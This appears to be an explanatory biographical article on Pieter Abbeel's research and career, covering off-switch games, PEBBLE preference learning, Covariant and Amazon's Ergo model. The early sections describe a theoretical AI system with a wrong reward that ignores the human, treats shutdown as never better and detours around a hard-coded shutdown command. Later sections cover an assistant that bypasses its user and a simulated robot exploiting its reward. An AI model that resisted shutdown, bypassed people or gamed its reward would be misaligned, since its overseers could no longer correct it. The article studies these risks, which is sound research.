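The theorem assumes that the robot is uncertain about the right things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, showed what can happen when it isn't. In Carey's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the system calculates the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ.

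The faulty system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, the action is actually worth −50. The error occurs together with this value of θ 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The human can't make up this loss in the other 95 per cent of cases, where she can gain at most 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that stopping is never better, whatever the value of θ.

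Carey then had the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. This made the human's average result positive again, at 0.9, but only if the system could not avoid the point where the command could reach it. If there was a detour, the faulty system took it. He concluded that the theorems "are no substitute for a working shutdown button", and that engineers should aim for a small shutdown module that they can check thoroughly and that works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

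Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell had already proposed a partial safeguard in 2017. Their robot obeys every order for a trial period while checking whether its model of the human predicts those orders, and keeps obeying if the model fails the test. Carey replied that a system that can't distinguish shutting down from another action could pass the test and still do the wrong thing. In a discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a commenter accepted Carey's point but noted that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but a small module has far fewer places where an error could go unnoticed than a complete model of what people might want.

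The post itself examined three other assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational, and that asking doesn't burden the human. For the confident robot above, waiting is worth 9 with a faultless human and acting is worth 7, so the robot should act without asking if the burden of a question, in time or delay, is more than 2.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the AI system knows. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system her computer runs. Her AI assistant doesn't know this, but it does know which version its deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

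| Computer runs | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide based only on her own version. She refuses on 1.0, where the average is −1, and agrees on 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. If the assistant runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the version 2.0 code, the average rises to 1.75. An assistant may therefore do best to bypass even a perfectly rational person. The researchers, who included Russell, also proved that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. This makes Carey's problem harder, because a person who is bypassed can't easily tell whether the assistant knows something she doesn't or has the wrong reward.

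Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, added that an uncertain system might not value learning what people want, or might not learn it correctly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead replaces the single uncertain reward with several separate rewards ranked by priority, so that the system considers its task only after satisfying the rewards for safety.

Abbeel also co-wrote two papers on other sources of evidence about what people want. In inverse reward design (2017), which Hadfield-Menell discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021), the robot treats the reward an engineer wrote as a clue to what the engineer wanted in the situations they had in mind. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), experiments showed that this made reward exploitation less likely. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Shah, Krasheninnikov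 and colleagues, uses the way people have already arranged their surroundings as evidence. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it, so a robot should do the same.

### Learning from comparisons

Cooperative inverse RL gives little guidance on how people should communicate their wishes in practice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) pointed out that an efficient solution to the game might have the human transmit the reward's parameters to the robot, which no real person can do. But people can usually say which of two attempts at a task is better.

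Christiano, Leike and colleagues built on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Abbeel was not a co-author, though he and some of the co-authors worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. In this method, a person compares pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or game. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and RL trains the policy on the model's reward. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of the system's experience. But the method still took a lot of human effort, and training was slow because it used TRPO and a similar algorithm, which both need fresh data.

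Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, set out to get more from each answer. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The robot explores for 10,000 time steps without any feedback. It earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited.
2. A teacher answers a batch of preference queries, each of which asks which of two clips is better. The reward model learns from the answers.
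3. The algorithm uses the new reward model to recalculate the reward for every experience in storage.
4. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on the stored experience while the robot collects more. After a set interval, the procedure returns to step 2.

Step 1 makes the early questions useful. An untrained robot mostly twitches, so a teacher comparing two clips of it has little basis for preferring one.

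In step 2, the reward model gives each moment of a clip a reward and adds these up to get a total, R. It turns two totals into a prediction with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) ).

If the totals are 3 and 2, the probability is e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so totals of 103 and 102 give the same answer. This is the maximum entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues applied to a choice between two paths.

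Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's answer. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the teacher prefers clip 1 and 1.31 if she prefers clip 2, so an unexpected answer changes the model more. The algorithm also selects pairs for which the predicted probability is close to 50 per cent, which is meant to make the teacher's answers more informative. This worked better than random selection for a simulated four-legged robot but made little difference for simpler robots.

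Step 3 lets the algorithm reuse old data. If the reward model at first gives hopping on one leg a reward of 0.8, then lowers it to 0.1 after more answers, a policy trained without relabelling would see both rewards for the same behaviour. Christiano and colleagues avoided this conflict by training only on fresh data. PEBBLE keeps the old data and corrects the labels, which takes some computation but no further human effort.

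### How well PEBBLE worked

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running tasks, with ten runs of each. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 queries, while their updated version of the 2017 method, which used PPO, received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. The updated 2017 method did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own RL algorithm is fairer than comparing their raw scores, because soft actor-critic generally learns from less data than PPO. In a separate test on the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance greatly and exploration improved it further.

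PEBBLE also matched soft actor-critic on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or a drawer. These tasks required far more feedback, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 queries. If a person took five seconds to answer each query, 1,400 queries would take about two hours and 50,000 would take about 69 hours.

A program, rather than a person, answered these queries by comparing the two clips' true rewards and always choosing the clip with the higher one. This made it possible to run many experiments and measure the results exactly, but it left out the fatigue, changes of mind and mistakes of a human teacher.

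In a smaller set of experiments, the researchers acted as teachers, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries and a four-legged one to wave a front leg with 200. They also corrected a case of reward exploitation, in which a two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. It learned to walk on both after 200 queries. A few answers can therefore be enough, but these teachers had designed the algorithm and knew what it needed, so the experiments don't show how well other people would do.

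The walker's fault was also easy to see in a one-second clip. People can't correct faults they can't see. Garber and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lang and others in which feedback from people with an incomplete view led AI systems to produce output that looked good but had hidden flaws.

The off-switch game was meant to give a robot a reason to wait when it is uncertain about the reward. PEBBLE does not create this incentive. It uses its reward model's uncertainty to help choose which questions to ask, but its policy maximizes the estimated reward as if it were correct. RUNE, a 2022 successor that Abbeel co-wrote, gives the robot a bonus where several reward models disagree, as *UBP2* (2026) explains. Uncertainty therefore encourages the robot to try things rather than wait, which does no harm in a simulator.

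### Imperfect teachers and later comparisons

In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues replaced the perfect teacher with simulated teachers that had human failings. *RIME* (2024) describes one that answers "equal" when the clips' rewards are close and another that gives the wrong answer at a fixed rate. In the *B-Pref* experiments, wrong answers could seriously damage learning even when they made up only a tenth of all answers.

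The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain this. If the model's total for one clip is 5 higher than for the other, the formula gives a probability above 99 per cent that the teacher will choose that clip. A correct answer barely raises the difference, and a wrong one lowers it about 150 times (e⁵) as strongly. Under the formula, mistakes become rarer as the difference between clips grows, but a teacher who errs at a fixed rate makes them just as often when the better clip is obvious.

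PEBBLE has since become a common starting point for other methods. *SENIOR* (2025) builds on it and also compares against it, while *Residual Reward Models* (2025) builds on it and keeps its schedule of queries. *PB²* (2025) compares against PEBBLE and three other established methods, and simulates a teacher who answers at random when two clips are nearly equal. *UBP2* (2026) instead compares its method with RUNE and one other method that came after PEBBLE. Researchers still use perfect simulated teachers, although *SENIOR* acknowledges that results with them show the best performance one could hope for. *SENIOR* also includes four tasks on a physical robot.

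Abbeel and Kimin Lee, one of PEBBLE's two lead authors, later used human feedback to train image generators. *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) trained a reward model on people's judgements of whether images matched their descriptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) used reinforcement learning to improve a generator's score on a reward of this kind.

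### The share of safety research

The papers on cooperative inverse RL and the off switch are safety research by their stated aims. The first is meant to align robots' values with those of the people around them, and the second to keep AI systems from preventing a shutdown. CHAI helped to fund both. Their lead author was Hadfield-Menell, a PhD student whom Dragan, Abbeel and Russell advised together, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. He also led the work on inverse reward design. Researchers at Berkeley continued this research without Abbeel. For example, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), including Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan, made the game much faster to solve in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

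PEBBLE was more clearly a product of Abbeel's own group, as he was its only senior author. Its main aim was to reduce the human effort needed to train robots, and it presented preventing reward exploitation as a further benefit. Its funders included the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and the Chinese company Tencent, but not CHAI.

The titles of Abbeel's papers give a rough measure of how much of his later research concerned safety. The csauthors.net bibliography *Pieter Abbeel* lists 92 conference papers from 2022 to 2024. Two of them, about 2 per cent, have titles about attacks on AI systems or ways around their safeguards. *Tensor Trust* is about malicious instructions hidden in a language model's input, and *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* is about testing methods for getting a model to answer forbidden questions. Another four titles mention human preferences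 or feedback, which brings the share to 6.5 per cent. The count misses relevant papers whose titles don't mention these subjects, such as the second image-generator paper, and leaves out preprints, including a 2023 policy paper on managing AI risks. It also includes papers that other groups led.

Other researchers led both safety papers, which date from 2024. dblp's *Pieter Abbeel* page lists Sam Toyer first on *Tensor Trust* and Alexandra Souly first on *StrongREJECT*. Justin Svegliato, a research scientist at CHAI, worked on both, and Russell is the last author of *Tensor Trust*.

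## Covariant, the podcast and Amazon, 2017 to 2026

Abbeel founded Embodied Intelligence in October 2017 with three of his Berkeley students, Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang, to sell the kind of robot learning they had studied there. They planned to teach robots through virtual-reality headsets, as in their Berkeley study, and then improve the results with reinforcement learning. Factories usually pay engineers to program a robot separately for each job. With a learning system, a new job would need new demonstrations but little new code.

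The company, renamed Covariant, launched publicly in January 2020 and concentrated on warehouses. An industrial arm can repeat a fixed movement all day, but an online order may include a bottle, a bag of screws or a shirt in loose plastic, lying at any angle under other things. Picking also suits machine learning because an attempt takes seconds, a failure usually does little harm, and the robot can check at once whether it is holding something. A company with many working robots therefore collects training data without human demonstrations.

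One early robot, at an electrical wholesaler's warehouse near Berlin, handled about 10,000 kinds of item with more than 99 per cent accuracy. That was slightly better than the best result in the headset study, and the job was far more varied. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a station making 5,000 picks a day would still make 50 errors.

### RFM-1

In March 2024 Covariant announced RFM-1, a robotics foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and reused across many robots and tasks. It had 8 billion parameters, compared with 92,000 for the network that controlled a robot screwing caps onto bottles in 2015. Its training data included text, images, video, robot actions and sensor readings, much of it from Covariant's warehouse robots.

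RFM-1 works much like a language model. It converts every kind of data into tokens, the small units that a language model predicts one after another, and learns to predict the next token in a sequence that mixes different kinds of data. Its output depends on what comes first in the sequence. It can predict the actions that would carry out an instruction when given the instruction in words and a picture of a bin, or predict a video of what will happen to the objects in the bin when given a picture and a planned grasp.

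The second use lets a robot compare plans before it moves. If the predicted video for one grasp shows a box coming out cleanly and the video for another shows it tipping over, the robot can choose the first grasp. The videos don't show which result people want, so someone still has to supply the goal as an instruction, a reward or a set of demonstrations.

Covariant acknowledged that the predicted videos were coarse, at roughly 512 by 512 pixels and five frames a second. At that rate, a dropped object can fall about 20 centimetres between frames, so the model could miss the start of a slip. Covariant described its tests on recorded warehouse data as promising but had not yet deployed RFM-1 for customers. In a demonstration for *MIT Technology Review*, a robot asked to return a banana to a bin picked up a sponge, an apple and several other objects first. Chen said that the model did not understand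 the new concept and might work poorly where it lacked good training data.

### The Amazon deal

In August 2024, Amazon agreed to license Covariant's robotics foundation models. It also hired Abbeel, Chen and Duan, along with about a quarter of Covariant's employees. Covariant continued to operate under a new chief executive.

In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that a whistleblower had complained to US regulators about the deal, valuing it at nearly $400 million and alleging that Amazon had structured it to avoid an antitrust review. US law requires companies to notify regulators before completing large acquisitions, but Amazon had not bought Covariant outright. The whistleblower argued that the deal had nevertheless left Covariant a "zombie" start-up. Amazon had described the licence as non-exclusive when it announced the deal, so Covariant could in principle license the same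 models to others. It is unclear how much that was worth to Covariant, which had just lost three of its four founders.

### Language models and robots at Amazon

Abbeel's first work at Amazon was on robotics. In December 2025 the company also put him in charge of its large language model research, in a reorganization that gave Peter DeSantis responsibility for AI models, custom chips and quantum computing.

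Amazon was then behind its main competitors. DeSantis admitted in June 2026 that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). He hoped to close the gap within a year. Meanwhile, Amazon was investing $33 billion in Anthropic, one of those competitors, and selling access to competitors' models through its cloud service, Bedrock.

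On December 1, 2026, Amazon's Frontier Model Research group released Ergo, a model for programming and multi-step office tasks. Ergo is an open-weights model, so anyone who accepts the licence can download its parameters, run it on their own computers and retrain it. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each token, which reduces the computing power it needs.

Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and other models. The table below compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and with three closed models from Anthropic: Opus 4.8, from the previous generation, and the current Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

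| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 40.8 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (public, programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 60.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 9.0 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal tests but trailed it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the internal tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. That rules out memorized answers, and nobody else could have tuned a model to tests they had never seen. However, the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, so Ergo may simply suit the work its developers had in mind. Gupta reported in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that Ergo scored 38 and Kimi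 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an outside company compiles.

DeSantis told the launch audience that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models, but close. That description is fair for DeepSWE, where Ergo even beat Opus 5.5, but on the longest tasks it scored less than a third of what Fable 5.2 did. Its clearer advantages over Kimi are speed and price. On AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with Kimi's 21.7 minutes and $1.58.

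Customers who download, retrain or host Ergo themselves are responsible for evaluating and safeguarding it, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. The licence also requires them to follow an acceptable-use policy. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, commits the company to testing its most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But tests of the original weights can't show how a copy will behave after someone retrains it, and Amazon can't withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

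For now, cost limits who can use the model this way. Gupta noted that Ergo's smallest official file is 626 gigabytes and that Amazon's instructions start with a server holding eight high-end Nvidia chips, which sells for $400,000 to $500,000. Renting one is much cheaper, so the cost will not stop a determined group.

The robotics side of Abbeel's job is closer to his research at Berkeley. FAR-1, a robotics model also released in December 2026, has 62 billion parameters, nearly eight times as many as RFM-1. It reportedly runs about 500 robots in production.

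### The podcast and public statements on risk

In 2021, Abbeel started *The Robot Brains*, a podcast in which he interviews researchers and entrepreneurs about AI and robotics. Early guests included Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later became one of the best-known people to warn about AI.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a policy paper from October 2023, is a better guide to Abbeel's own position. He wrote it with 23 others, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell and Dragan. They warned that advanced AI could cause large-scale social harm, help people with malicious aims and, in the worst case, lead to an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. They urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also said governments should require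 incident reports from developers, protect whistleblowers and be prepared to halt the development of exceptionally capable models that show dangerous abilities.

These claims are much stronger than any in Abbeel's technical papers. With so many authors, readers can't tell from the text which points mattered most to him, but he put his name to all of them and remained an author when *Science* published a revised version in May 2024. The same month, the Belgian newspaper *L'Echo* warned in the headline of an interview that companies too timid about AI risked disappearing. That was advice about adopting the technology, not about its dangers.

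The 2023 paper proposed halting dangerous models, which is possible while a model runs only on its developer's computers but much harder once others have downloaded the weights. Releasing Ergo openly does not contradict the paper, because the proposal concerned exceptionally capable systems and Ergo is well behind the best closed models. If Amazon reached the frontier, as DeSantis hopes, an equally open release would be harder to reconcile with the paper.
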